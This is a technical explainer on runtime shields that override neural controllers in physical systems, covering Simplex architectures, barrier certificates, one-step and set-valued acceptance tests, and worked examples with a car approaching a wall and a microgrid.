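# How a runtime shield decides when to override a neural controller

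## The network, the verified program and the decision between them

A runtime shield is software that sits between a neural network and the machine the network controls. The network might fly a drone, balance a pole or keep a car in its lane. Many times a second, it proposes what the motors or brakes should do next, and the shield checks each proposal before it reaches the machine. Proposals that pass go through unchanged. When one fails, a much simpler controller that engineers have mathematically proved safe supplies the action for that moment.

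Runtime shields belong to a wider family of devices that control engineers call run time assurance, and the controller they guard need not be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 went into a dive, and an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such protection is more pressing for learned controllers. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots whose pretrained models turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and lists monitoring and recovery among the mechanisms that deal with the consequences of physical action.

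### What the network does, and why a proof is hard

The trained network is a *neural policy*, written π, a function that takes the system's current state and returns a proposed action. The *state* s is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the *action* a is whatever the controller can set. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep upright. Its state is two numbers, the rod's angle and angular velocity, and the action is one number.

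A digital controller chooses an action at fixed intervals and holds it until the next choice. The length of this interval is the *control period* Δt, which was 0.01 seconds in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. If f(s, a) is the rate at which the state s changes under action a, then the next state s' is roughly s + f(s, a)Δt. This approximation, called Euler's method, is the simplest way for a computer to predict what an action will do. The engineer specifies the *unsafe set*, the states that the system must never enter. For the pendulum, it might be every state in which the rod leans more than 23 degrees from upright.

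Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a policy, adjusts the network's weights to collect as much reward as possible over simulated runs of limited length. High reward on those runs is evidence of good behavior, but not proof. The pendulum network had two hidden layers, of 240 and 200 neurons. Zhu and colleagues ran it on its own with the 23-degree limit and counted 60 unsafe cases in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Even if they had counted none, the runs would not have shown that the network was safe after step 5,000 or from starting states they hadn't sampled.

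A proof would have to show that no run from any permitted starting state, however long, reaches the unsafe set. This is hard because the network's output changes the system's state, which then becomes the network's next input. The proof has to follow tens of thousands of weights and the physics together through an unlimited number of these steps. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2019 that the leading network verifiers were ineffective over an unlimited horizon when the dynamics were complex. That finding can't be used to judge current verifiers. Still, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, judged that reinforcement learning in general continued to fall short on guarantees of safety or stability.

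### Why a simpler program can be proved safe

The *backup program* P, which papers also call the baseline, recovery or safety controller, does the same job as the network but is much simpler. For one version of the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues' entire program computes −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. If the rod leans right and is still falling right, the program pushes left. Because the expression is so small, a constraint solver can reason about it for all states at once, given a polynomial description of the physics.

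The proof works by induction and rests on an *invariant*: a set φ of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup program is in control. A function E defines the set by assigning a number to every state, so that φ = {s : E(s) ≤ 0}. Three facts together make the proof:

- E is positive on every unsafe state, so φ contains none of them.
- E is zero or negative on every permitted starting state, so the system begins inside φ.
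- One step under the backup program never increases E.

Unlimited time comes in through the third fact. If s lies in φ, then the next state s' does too, and the same fact then applies to s', and so on for as long as the system runs. A statement about a single step, proved for every state, does the work of checking infinitely many steps. How to find a suitable P and E is a separate problem, and here both count as given. (Much of the control literature, Hobbs and colleagues included, writes safe sets with the opposite sign, as h(s) ≥ 0. Setting E = −h converts one form to the other.)

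A shield needs to keep the system in *recoverable* states, from which the backup program can keep it safe from then on. A state can be outside the unsafe set and still be unrecoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. Every state in φ is recoverable, but φ may leave out some recoverable states because the methods that find invariants tend to underestimate. Which states are recoverable also depends on the backup program. With the same car on the same road, a program that brakes gently has fewer recoverable states than one that brakes hard.

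### What the proof leaves open

From a state inside φ, the backup program's action leads to another state inside φ, but the network may propose a different action, which can take the system outside φ. Zhu and colleagues state explicitly that the program's safety proof does not transfer to the network, even though they derived the program from the network, because the network may behave in ways that the program does not capture.

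The safety of the pair depends on the rule that chooses between them. The core of that rule is the *acceptance test*, the condition that a proposed action must meet before the system executes it. Suppose that the system starts in a recoverable state and that the test accepts an action only if it leads safely to another recoverable state. If the network's action passes, the test ensures that the next state is recoverable. If the action fails, the backup program acts instead, and it can guarantee that the next state is recoverable. Either way, the system is again in a recoverable state, so the same argument applies to the next step.

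This argument does not depend on the network, so its conclusion holds even if the network is badly trained or replaced. The practical benefit, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that the safety verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. The argument does need a correct measurement of the current state, a correct prediction of where the action leads, and a decision that arrives on time. An error in any of these can break the guarantee even though the proof about P remains valid.

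An *override*, or intervention, is a control step at which the backup program's action replaces the network's. In the 23-degree pendulum experiment, the shield made 65 overrides in five million decisions and prevented all the unsafe cases. Designers keep the network, even though the program has a proof, because it performs better. On all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks, the shielded network needed fewer steps on average than the program alone to settle into a steady state. The averages were 44.2 steps against 58.6 for the pendulum, and 145.9 against 513.6 for a car that had to stay out of the canals beside a road. These results come from simulations, and the programs were chosen for being provable, so the size of the gap may be a poor guide to how a well-tuned conventional controller would perform.

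### From Simplex to shields

The idea of using a trusted controller to guard an untrusted one predates its use with neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wrote about factories where people were afraid to update the software. In one anecdote, a research department demonstrated a better production process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down.

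The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote. But copies share design errors, and voting makes upgrades nearly impossible. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, any bug in the new version can affect the plant. The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues lets the controllers differ. New software runs the plant while a trusted safety controller is ready to take over, and the system checks whether the plant stays within its safety limits. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the architecture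 to a vapor deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha restated the principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, read it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The technique even applies to sorting. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, under a guard that lets it rearrange items but not alter them, and a quick check tests whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

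In a physical system, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to check that the resulting state stays within the margin where the simple controller works. Commands that might lead to instability are rejected, and all others are accepted. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The reliability of the margin depends on how well the system is understood. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) later added an uncertainty monitor to the switching logic so that the architecture could handle some physical failures as well as software ones.

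Reinforcement learning researchers often call this kind of protection a *shield*. According to Hobbs and colleagues, work on safe reinforcement learning generally either changes the training objective to reduce risk or runs an assurance mechanism (the shield) during training. Zhu and colleagues obtained the backup program from the network itself. They searched for a simple program that imitates the network as closely as a safety proof permits, and they expected a shield built on it to interrupt the network only rarely.

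Their method also allows the safety limits to change without retraining the network. When they tightened the pendulum's limits to 30 degrees, the existing network entered the unsafe set 41 times in 1,000 runs. A newly synthesized program and invariant prevented all 41, overriding the network in 414 of five million decisions. The older arrangement, with a conventional controller as the backup, is also still in use. Jäger and colleagues use a conventional controller to back up a learned one in a delivery robot that has to stay on a sidewalk about two meters wide.

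### Four questions for any override rule

Here, *shield* means the acceptance test, the backup program and the *return rule* together. The return rule is the condition for giving control back to the network after an override. Shield designs differ mostly in how they answer four questions.

1. What does the shield predict? It may compute the one state that the proposed action should produce, or every state that could result once disturbances come into play. It may also simulate the path that the backup program would follow afterwards.
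2. How far ahead does it look? This is the *lookahead horizon*. Some tests stop after a single control period and rely on an invariant for everything later, while others simulate a whole recovery maneuver.
3. What replaces a rejected action? In the Simplex tradition it is the backup program's action, in full. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that solve a small optimization problem at each step and apply the safe action closest to the one proposed.
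4. When does the network get control back? It can happen as soon as the test passes again, or only after a separate condition holds, such as a minimum time under the backup program.

A shield's design choices interact, and bad combinations fail in recognizable ways. The shield may switch rapidly between the network and the backup program (*chattering*), override actions that would have been safe (*conservatism*), or intervene too late for the backup program to help.

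### A car approaching a wall

A car driving straight at a wall is simple enough to work out by hand under each kind of rule, and Hobbs and colleagues use the same system in their tutorial. The state is s = (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in meters and v ≥ 0 is the speed toward it in meters per second. The unsafe set is d < 0, so a car that comes to rest exactly at the wall counts as safe. At each step the network proposes an acceleration a, positive toward the wall, and the car holds the chosen acceleration for Δt = 0.1 s. While the car is rolling, the next state is

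d' = d − vΔt − ½aΔt²

v' = v + aΔt

The backup program brakes at 5 m/s² (a = −5) until the car stops, then keeps it stopped. The car needs v²/10 meters to stop from speed v. The invariant is therefore v² ≤ 10d, or E(s) = v² − 10d ≤ 0 in the general notation. It contains exactly the states from which the program can stop in time.

The last term in the equation for d' is small, but the example does not work without it. With the term included, a braking step leaves E unchanged, so the car cannot leave φ under the backup program. Euler's method drops the term, which would make E appear to rise by 0.25 at every full braking step. A car on the edge of the invariant would then seem to leave it even though it was braking fully.

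## Testing the next state against a verified invariant

A shield can work by looking only one control period ahead, because the invariant takes care of everything later. Zhu and colleagues present such a rule as Algorithm 3 of their paper. At every control step it runs three lines:

```
1   s' = s + f(s, π(s)) Δt
2   if E(s') ≤ 0, execute π(s)
3   otherwise, execute P(s)
```

The first line runs the network on the current state s and feeds the proposed action to a model of the physics, which predicts the state s' that the machine would reach one control period later. The second line evaluates E at s' before the machine acts. If the value is zero or negative, s' lies in the invariant φ, and the shield passes the action through unchanged. If the value is positive, the third line discards the action and runs the backup program on s.

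At run time, the shield adds only one step of simple arithmetic and one evaluation of E to the work of running the network, plus an evaluation of P when it overrides. The heavy computation happens before deployment, when a verifier proves that φ is an invariant. Because of that proof, the shield never needs to predict what P's action will do.

Algorithm 3 tests s' rather than s so that it can block a step out of φ before the system takes it. If it tested s, the network would stay in control until the system had already left φ. One bad step is enough to leave φ, and the proof about P does not cover states outside it, so switching to the backup program at that point may be too late.

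The shield applies the rule independently at each step, so after an override the network regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes. The test does not measure how well a proposal serves the task, so a network can steer away from its destination indefinitely, as long as every next state is in φ.

### What E has to satisfy

Control theorists call a function like E a *barrier certificate*. The backup program's proof uses the three conditions that define one: E(s) > 0 on unsafe states, E(s) ≤ 0 on initial states, and E(s') ≤ E(s) whenever s' follows s under P.

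Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, use the same three conditions and show that every safe discrete-time system has such a function. Their proof sets E to 0 on every state reachable from the initial states and to 1 everywhere else, which satisfies all three conditions. So if a search finds no certificate for a safe program, either the search missed one or none exists among the kind of functions it considered.

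The construction doesn't help in practice, because writing it down requires knowing every reachable state, which the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also make a poor shield, because φ would contain only states that the backup program can reach by itself, and the network could never take the system outside them. A useful φ has to be much larger than the proof of P alone would require.

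A larger set also needs a stronger proof. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) states the general principle behind these certificates: a function proves a system safe if it is zero or negative on every reachable state and positive on every unsafe one. This is enough for a controller that runs alone, but not for a shield. Suppose the only initial state is a car parked 10 meters from the wall. The backup program keeps a stopped car stopped, so the only reachable state is the parked car, and the function E(s) = −d satisfies the principle. A shield built on this function would accept any action that doesn't put the car through the wall within the next tenth of a second. The network could then accelerate until braking could no longer prevent a crash.

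The third condition rules this function out because d still shrinks when a moving car brakes, so −d rises. The condition must hold throughout φ, including in states that P would never reach alone, because the network may take the system to any of them.

Outside φ, the condition is stronger than necessary, because a shield only needs P never to take the system from a state with E ≤ 0 to one with E > 0. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) relaxes the condition further by letting the certificate's value rise temporarily. E may increase by up to a small amount ε in any one step, as long as after k steps it is no higher than it was at the start. E must also exceed (k − 1)ε on every unsafe state, so that a temporary rise cannot take the system into one.

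A shield could use such a certificate without changing line 2. An accepted action always leads to a state with E ≤ 0. From there, the backup program might raise E slightly above zero, but it would never take the system into the unsafe set, and E would return to zero or below by the k-th consecutive override.

### Why the shielded system never leaves φ

With the original three conditions, the earlier argument about recoverable states becomes an exact proof by induction.

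Suppose s_t, the state at step t, is in φ. If the network's proposal passes the test, the next state s_{t+1} is the predicted s', which the test has shown to be in φ. If the proposal fails, the machine executes P(s_t), and the third condition gives E(s_{t+1}) ≤ E(s_t) ≤ 0. In both cases s_{t+1} is in φ, so a system that starts in φ stays there and, by the first condition, never enters an unsafe state.

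The proof depends on three assumptions about the world. First, the system has to start inside φ. A car that starts 9 meters from the wall at 10 m/s will hit it even if the shield overrides every proposal.

Second, the proof needs the model to be exact in both cases. An accepted action has to lead to exactly the s' that line 1 computed, and the machine has to respond to P as it did in the verifier's model. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same if-then-else rule but replaces the single s' with a set of possible next states, all of which must lie in φ. This relaxes the assumption but has a drawback.

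Third, the decision has to be immediate, although a real machine keeps moving while the computer works.

### The car, one step at a time

For the car, E(s) = v² − 10d, and the three conditions are easy to check. If d is negative, E is positive, so no unsafe state is in φ. Any set of starting states from which the car can stop in time satisfies the second condition. E stays constant under the backup program, which satisfies the third.

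Suppose that the car is 11.5 meters from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and that the network proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². Line 1 predicts the next state:

d' = 11.5 − 1 − 0.015 = 10.485 m

v' = 10 + 0.3 = 10.3 m/s

From 10.3 m/s the backup program needs 10.3²/10 = 10.609 meters to stop the car, but only 10.485 meters would remain, so the test fails and the shield brakes. In terms of the invariant, E(s') = 106.09 − 104.85 = 1.24. For this E, the square root of a positive value is the speed at which the car would hit the wall under full braking, here about 1.1 m/s. A rule that checked only the current state would have allowed the action, because before accelerating the car can still stop with 1.5 meters to spare.

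The same calculation gives a general test for this proposal. Call d − v²/10 the *spare distance*, the gap that would remain between the car and the wall if the backup program braked from now on. A car that travels a distance ℓ at constant acceleration a changes its v² by 2aℓ, so its stopping distance v²/10 changes by aℓ/5. It has also come ℓ closer to the wall. Altogether, the step reduces the spare distance by

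ℓ(1 + a/5)

At full braking, a = −5, this is zero, which is why overrides leave the spare distance unchanged. Coasting uses up exactly the distance traveled. Accelerating at 3 m/s² uses up 1.6 times the distance traveled, and in one control period the car travels ℓ = 0.1v + 0.015. The shield therefore accepts the proposal if

d − v²/10 ≥ 0.16v + 0.024

If the network goes on proposing +3 m/s², the first three steps look like this:

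| Step | d (m) | v (m/s) | Spare distance (m) | Needed to accept +3 (m) | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.500 | 10.0 | 1.500 | 1.624 | brake at 5 m/s² |
| 2 | 10.525 | 9.5 | 1.500 | 1.544 | brake at 5 m/s² |
| 3 | 9.600 | 9.0 | 1.500 | 1.464 | accelerate at 3 m/s² |

The third proposal passes because the car is slower after braking, so accelerating for a tenth of a second uses up less of its spare distance. Braking doesn't add any spare distance.

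After the third step, the car is 8.685 meters from the wall at 9.3 m/s and needs 8.649 meters to stop. One accepted action has used up all but 3.6 centimeters of the spare distance. This is consistent with the proof, because the state is in φ and the next proposal to accelerate will fail the test. But a four-millisecond delay before the brakes engaged would put the car into the wall. The test adds no safety margin, so an engineer who wants one has to build it into φ or the prediction.

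### The same test with a machine-checked proof

Researchers have proved tests of this form for much more general vehicles. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, introduce shields with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v, can accelerate at A or brake at B, and gets a new decision at most T seconds after the last. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

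x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating and the distance it then needs to stop. With A = 3, B = 5, T = 0.1 and d = e − x, the inequality becomes the car's test, and the invariant x + v²/(2B) ≤ e becomes the car's invariant, v² ≤ 10d.

Such proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check them. One proof covers every train or car of this kind because A, B and T stay symbols throughout.

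Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, used KeYmaera X on several versions of a safety controller for a self-driving car that must stop before a critical position. In one simulation, that position is at 28 meters, and the car follows its ordinary controller for 4.15 seconds before the safety controller brakes at 5 m/s².

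Their first version assumes full acceleration for the whole period, whatever the ordinary controller has requested, and checks whether the car could still stop afterwards. The third version uses the requested acceleration instead, as Algorithm 3 does. Both have machine-checked safety proofs, but they can make different decisions. Suppose that the network can request at most 3 m/s², and that it requests coasting when the car is 11.5 meters from the wall at 10 m/s. Coasting for the period and then braking to a stop takes 11 meters, so the third version accepts the request. The first version brakes because it assumes an acceleration of 3 m/s², which would bring the stopping distance to 11.624 meters.

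The more permissive version can accept an unsafe action, because the formulas for d' and v' hold only while the car is rolling, and a braking car can stop partway through a control period. The problem is easier to see with a long period. Suppose that Δt is one second, the car is 0.45 meters from the wall and approaching it at 2 m/s, and the network proposes to brake at 4 m/s². The formulas place the car at 0.45 meters again after one second, moving away from the wall at 2 m/s. E(s') is then 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the test accepts the action. But brakes can't push a car backwards, and the real car needs 0.5 meters to stop, so it hits the wall. The backup program, braking at 5 m/s², would have stopped it in 0.4 meters.

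Selvaraj and colleagues fixed the test by adding a case for braking that would stop the car within the period. In that case, the whole stopping distance at the requested rate, v²/(2|a|), has to fit in front of the wall. They could find the error because their model lets a control period end at any moment up to T, so the proof has to cover every instant of the period. They note that the incorrect formula would have been provable if the model had allowed only full periods. This also matters for Algorithm 3, because a proof in discrete steps covers only the states at the ends of control periods. With a period of 0.01 seconds, little can go wrong between those states, but ruling out a violation there takes a separate argument.

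Letting the period end early also means the proof covers irregular timing, provided no decision arrives late. An early decision does no harm because the car has used less of its spare distance than the test allowed for.

### When the program has several branches

One simple formula often can't be proved safe from every permitted starting state, so Zhu and colleagues let the backup program have several branches, each with its own formula and invariant. They illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its state is a position x and a velocity y. The velocity changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where a is the force the controller applies. The oscillator may start anywhere with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is unsafe if either x or y leaves the range from −5 to 5.

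Their search first produced the formula 0.39x − 1.41y, along with an invariant φ₁ defined by a fourth-degree polynomial. (The degree affects how much of the safe region an invariant can cover.) The proof was sound, but φ₁ left out some of the permitted starting states, among them x = 2.249, y = 2. The search began again from that point and found a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, with an invariant φ₂. Between them the two sets contain every permitted start. The finished program is

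```
if (x, y) is in φ₁:        a = 0.39x − 1.41y
else if (x, y) is in φ₂:   a = 0.88x − 2.34y
else:                      abort
```

The shield now uses the invariants in two places. In line 2, it accepts the network's proposal if the predicted state s' lies in φ₁ or φ₂. In line 3, it selects the formula using the current state s. It can't use s' for this because a rejected s' is in neither set.

Suppose the oscillator is in φ₁ but not in φ₂. The network may propose an action that takes it out of φ₁ and into φ₂, and the shield will accept it because the second formula can keep the system safe from there. If the proposed action leads out of both sets, the shield uses the first formula instead, which is proven to keep the next state in φ₁. A shield that required the system to stay in the set it started in would be just as safe, but it would override the network more often.

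The induction now shows that the state always lies in at least one of the sets. If the program accepts an action, the test has confirmed that the next state is in one of them. If it overrides the action, it uses the formula for a set that contains s, and the next state stays in that set because the set is invariant under the formula. If s is in both sets, the program uses the first formula, although either would work. As long as the assumptions hold, the program never reaches its abort line.

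The two certificates can be merged for the test in line 2 by taking E to be the smaller of E₁ and E₂, which is zero or negative exactly when the state is in at least one set. However, the merged function may break the third barrier condition. Suppose that E₁ = −1 and E₂ = −5, so that E = −5. The first formula acts because the state is in φ₁, and it need not keep E₂ down. If E₁ stays at −1 while E₂ rises to 3, E rises from −5 to −1, but the system is still in φ₁ and safe. The shield relies on E never crossing zero, and the merged function keeps that property.

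### The pendulum at 30 degrees

In the 30-degree pendulum experiment of Zhu and colleagues, this rule triggered 414 overrides and prevented all 41 entries into the unsafe region. That is about one override in every 12,000 decisions, and about ten for every entry prevented, compared with close to one per entry in the 23-degree experiment. It is unclear from the totals how many of the 414 were necessary. Keeping a falling pendulum inside φ may take several overrides in a row, and some of the rejected actions may have been harmless.

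The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations moved the pendulum with the same model that the shield used for its predictions. Line 1 was therefore never wrong, and if the proof was correct, no violation could occur. A violation would have pointed to a bug in the software or a mistake in the proof. The experiment does show that the network was unsafe often enough to need a shield, but rarely enough that the shield seldom had to override it. These runs could not measure how well the rule would protect a physical pendulum, whose motor and hinge never match the equations exactly.

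## When the prediction is wrong: testing every state that could come next

The one-step test depends on its prediction, and an error of a centimeter and a half is enough to defeat it. Suppose that the car is 11.615 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, and that the network again proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². If the shield predicts with Euler's method, it leaves out the ½aΔt² term and gets

d' = 11.615 − 1 = 10.615 m

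v' = 10 + 0.3 = 10.3 m/s

This gives E(s') = 106.09 − 106.15 = −0.06, so the shield accepts the proposal. The real car speeds up during the period and ends it 10.600 meters from the wall, but it needs 10.609 meters to stop. Although the shield rejects every later proposal and brakes fully, the car hits the wall at 0.3 m/s.

The missing term makes the prediction too pessimistic when the network brakes and too optimistic when it accelerates. The shield matters most during acceleration. A control period of 0.01 seconds would shrink the error to 0.15 millimeters but not remove it.

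Numerical integration is only one source of error, and often a small one. Zhu and colleagues also replace the non-polynomial terms in the pendulum's equations with Taylor polynomials, so the model differs from the pendulum before any integration starts. Three other sources affect almost every machine:

- *Disturbance.* Wind, a slope or worn brakes change the motion in ways that the model omits.
- *Sensor error.* If the speedometer shows 10 m/s when the car is doing 10.1, the shield underestimates the stopping distance by 20 centimeters.
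- *Motion between samples.* A machine can be unsafe partway through a control period, as with the braking car and the one-second period.

### Accepting an action only if the whole set is safe

Anderson and colleagues designed their set-valued rule for REVEL, a system that keeps a shield around the network while the network is still learning, when its proposals are at their least reliable. Write N(s, a) for a set that contains every state the machine could reach one period after taking action a in state s. The rule is then

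```
if every state in N(s, π(s)) lies in φ, execute π(s)
otherwise, execute P(s)
```

N may contain states that the machine could never reach, which makes it an *over-approximation*. These extra states can cause a needless override but never a violation. A missing state is dangerous because the machine might enter it.

The same uncertainty applies to the backup program as to the network, so the invariant also needs a stronger proof. For every state s in φ, the whole set N(s, P(s)) must lie in φ. Once a verifier has proved this, the earlier induction holds whichever state in that set the machine reaches.

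Anderson and colleagues built the sets by hand for ten simulated control problems, starting from the physics of each. Where the equations contained a sine or cosine, they bounded the curve with one piecewise linear function above it and another below. The true value always lies between these bounds, whereas a Taylor polynomial gives a single, slightly wrong value. Their verifier then tracked sets of states as boxes, with a separate range for each variable.

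One of the ten problems is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another as closely as it can without hitting it. The disturbance is the lead car's acceleration, which is drawn at every step from a truncated normal distribution, and N has to cover every value that could be drawn. The distribution has to be truncated because an ordinary normal distribution gives some probability to any acceleration, however extreme, so no bounded set would contain every outcome.

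Two standard training methods without a shield led to collisions with the lead car in this problem. One, which penalized violations in its reward, averaged 4 safety violations per training run. The other, designed for safe exploration, averaged 673. Both had violations in eight of the ten problems. REVEL's guarantee in these experiments covered a fixed number of steps from any state in φ, so it was weaker than the guarantee of a full invariant, which has no step limit.

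### One step with an uncertain acceleration

Suppose the car's real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. A command of +3 m/s² then produces an acceleration between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s², and full braking produces a deceleration between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s².

The invariant has to change first. The car can count on only 4.5 m/s² of braking, so it needs up to v²/9 meters to stop, and φ becomes the set where E(s) = v² − 9d ≤ 0. Now let the car be 13 meters from the wall at 10 m/s. After one period at +3, its state lies in the box

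11.9825 ≤ d' ≤ 11.9875

10.25 ≤ v' ≤ 10.35

Within the box, E is largest at the corner with the shortest distance and the highest speed, where it is 107.12 − 107.84 = −0.72. Checking this corner is therefore enough, and the shield accepts.

The box contains states that the car cannot reach. A stronger push both raises the speed and shortens the distance, so the car could never end the period with the highest speed and the longest distance. These extra states don't change the shield's decision here, because the car can reach the worst corner, which has the highest speed and the shortest distance. In other systems the worst corner may be unreachable, and the shield will then reject a safe action.

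The uncertainty moves the point at which the shield first accepts +3 at this speed:

| Prediction | Invariant | Distance needed to accept +3 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's method | v² ≤ 10d | 11.609 |
| Exact formula | v² ≤ 10d | 11.624 |
| Box of possible states | v² ≤ 10d | 11.730 |
| Box of possible states | v² ≤ 9d | 12.920 |

Replacing the single predicted state with a box adds about 11 centimeters. Allowing for weaker brakes adds another 1.19 meters, because the uncertainty lasts the whole stop, not just one period. A designer could easily make the mistake in the third row, because the test looks cautious even though the invariant still assumes perfect brakes. A car accepted at 11.75 meters under that rule could hit the wall at more than 3 m/s even if the disturbance stays within its bound.

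The rule of Anderson and colleagues assumes the current state s is known. The same test can handle sensor error if it starts from every state consistent with the reading and collects every state that could follow. The proof about P must then also allow for misread states, which is easy for a program that always brakes but harder for one whose action depends on the reading.

### Bounding E with a Taylor expansion

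Computing a set of reachable states at every control step can be expensive. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, avoid it by bounding a single number, the value of E after the coming period. (They write safe states as h ≥ 0, so the formulas here use E = −h.)

Their certificate describes continuous motion, and its third condition limits how fast E can change under the backup program. E may rise while the state is deep inside φ, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as E approaches zero.

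The test predicts E with a Taylor expansion. Let E⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a) be the i-th time derivative of E in state s while the machine holds action a, which the chain rule gives from the equations of motion. The prediction of degree n is

Ê(s, a) = E(s) + E⁽¹⁾(s, a)Δt + E⁽²⁾(s, a)Δt²/2 + … + E⁽ⁿ⁾(s, a)Δtⁿ/n!

By Taylor's theorem, the error of this prediction equals the next term of the series, with its derivative taken at some unknown moment during the period. Since nobody knows the moment, Damare and colleagues use the worst value anywhere in the *admissible region* A, a box of operating limits on the state variables:

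λ(a) = the maximum over all s in A of |E⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(s, a)| Δtⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

This bound holds only if the state stays inside A for the whole period, so the test needs a second check. For each variable, the designer multiplies the fastest rate of change anywhere in A by Δt, which gives the most that the variable can rise or fall in one period. The designer then moves the limits of A inward by these amounts to get a smaller box, A_r(a). A state that starts the period in A_r(a) can't cross the margin between the two boxes before the period ends, so it stays inside A.

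The shield overrides the network if

Ê(s, a) + λ(a) ≥ 0, or s lies outside A_r(a)

Damare and colleagues state the theorem that a system under this rule stays safe forever if it starts in a recoverable state. The proof needs both checks. If s lies in A_r(a), the state remains in A and λ bounds the prediction error; otherwise, λ could be too small. If Ê + λ is also negative, the true value of E is negative at the end of the period, which puts the next state in φ. Without this second check, the shield could accept a state that respects every operating limit but is still unrecoverable, such as that of a fast car close to the wall.

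The proof has a gap, however. The test evaluates Ê only at the end of the period, but the proof uses the result as a bound for the whole period. E could rise above zero and fall back between two samples, as when a drone cuts the corner of a building. Requiring the polynomial plus λ to be negative at every moment up to Δt would close the gap.

In the car example, the remainder changes the shield's decision. With E = v² − 10d and a command of +3, the first derivative is 16v and the second is 48 in every state. At 11.615 meters and 10 m/s, E is −16.15. A first-degree expansion adds 160 × 0.1 and gives −0.15, so the shield would approve the action, as it did with Euler's method. Adding the remainder bound, λ = 48 × 0.01/2 = 0.24, raises the prediction to 0.09, so the shield overrides. Here 0.09 is the exact value of E after the period because the second derivative is constant. In most systems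 the second derivative varies, and λ overstates the error.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test that leaves out the remainder. It is designed for groups of robots, where one robot does not know what its neighbors will do next. The test uses the worst possible action instead of the proposed one. It multiplies the fastest rate at which E could rise from the current state by Δt, and switches to the backup program if that rise could bring E to zero. For a car that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the calculation at 11.615 meters is again −16.15 + 16 = −0.15, so the network stays in control and the car can overshoot by the same 9 millimeters.

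The check on A_r can be crude. If A allows speeds of up to 30 m/s, a car could cover 3 meters in one period, so the shield overrides +3 whenever the wall is within 3 meters, even if the car is moving at only 1 m/s.

### The microgrid experiment

Damare and colleagues tried the rule on a microgrid, a small power system that can run on its own or connected to the main grid. They modeled solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery in RTDS, a simulator that the power industry uses. The neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels and had four hidden layers of 128 neurons. The backup program was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts its output in proportion to the deviation. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts, and the control period was 3.2 milliseconds.

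The heavy calculations took place in advance. At run time the shield evaluated polynomials, and the certificates had 41 to 92 terms, depending on which power sources were connected.

To find out how early the rule intervenes, the team replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. They ran it 100 times with only the solar panels connected, using a fourth-degree expansion. On average, the shield switched at 492.1 volts, 2.3 volts below the limit of 494.4. It switched after an average of 127.4 control periods, and the voltage would otherwise have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The shield was therefore at most about three periods early, and possibly less, because the backup program's last chance to prevent the violation also came before the violation itself.

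The trained network never triggered an override in 100 ordinary runs for each of three setups, so Damare and colleagues had to search for its failures. Their attack algorithm nudged states to make the network's action worse and kept those that led to a rejected action. From 100,000 starting states, it found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in the three setups. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the shield. The attacks tested only the shield's response to a bad network, as they report no runs in which the shield received false measurements.

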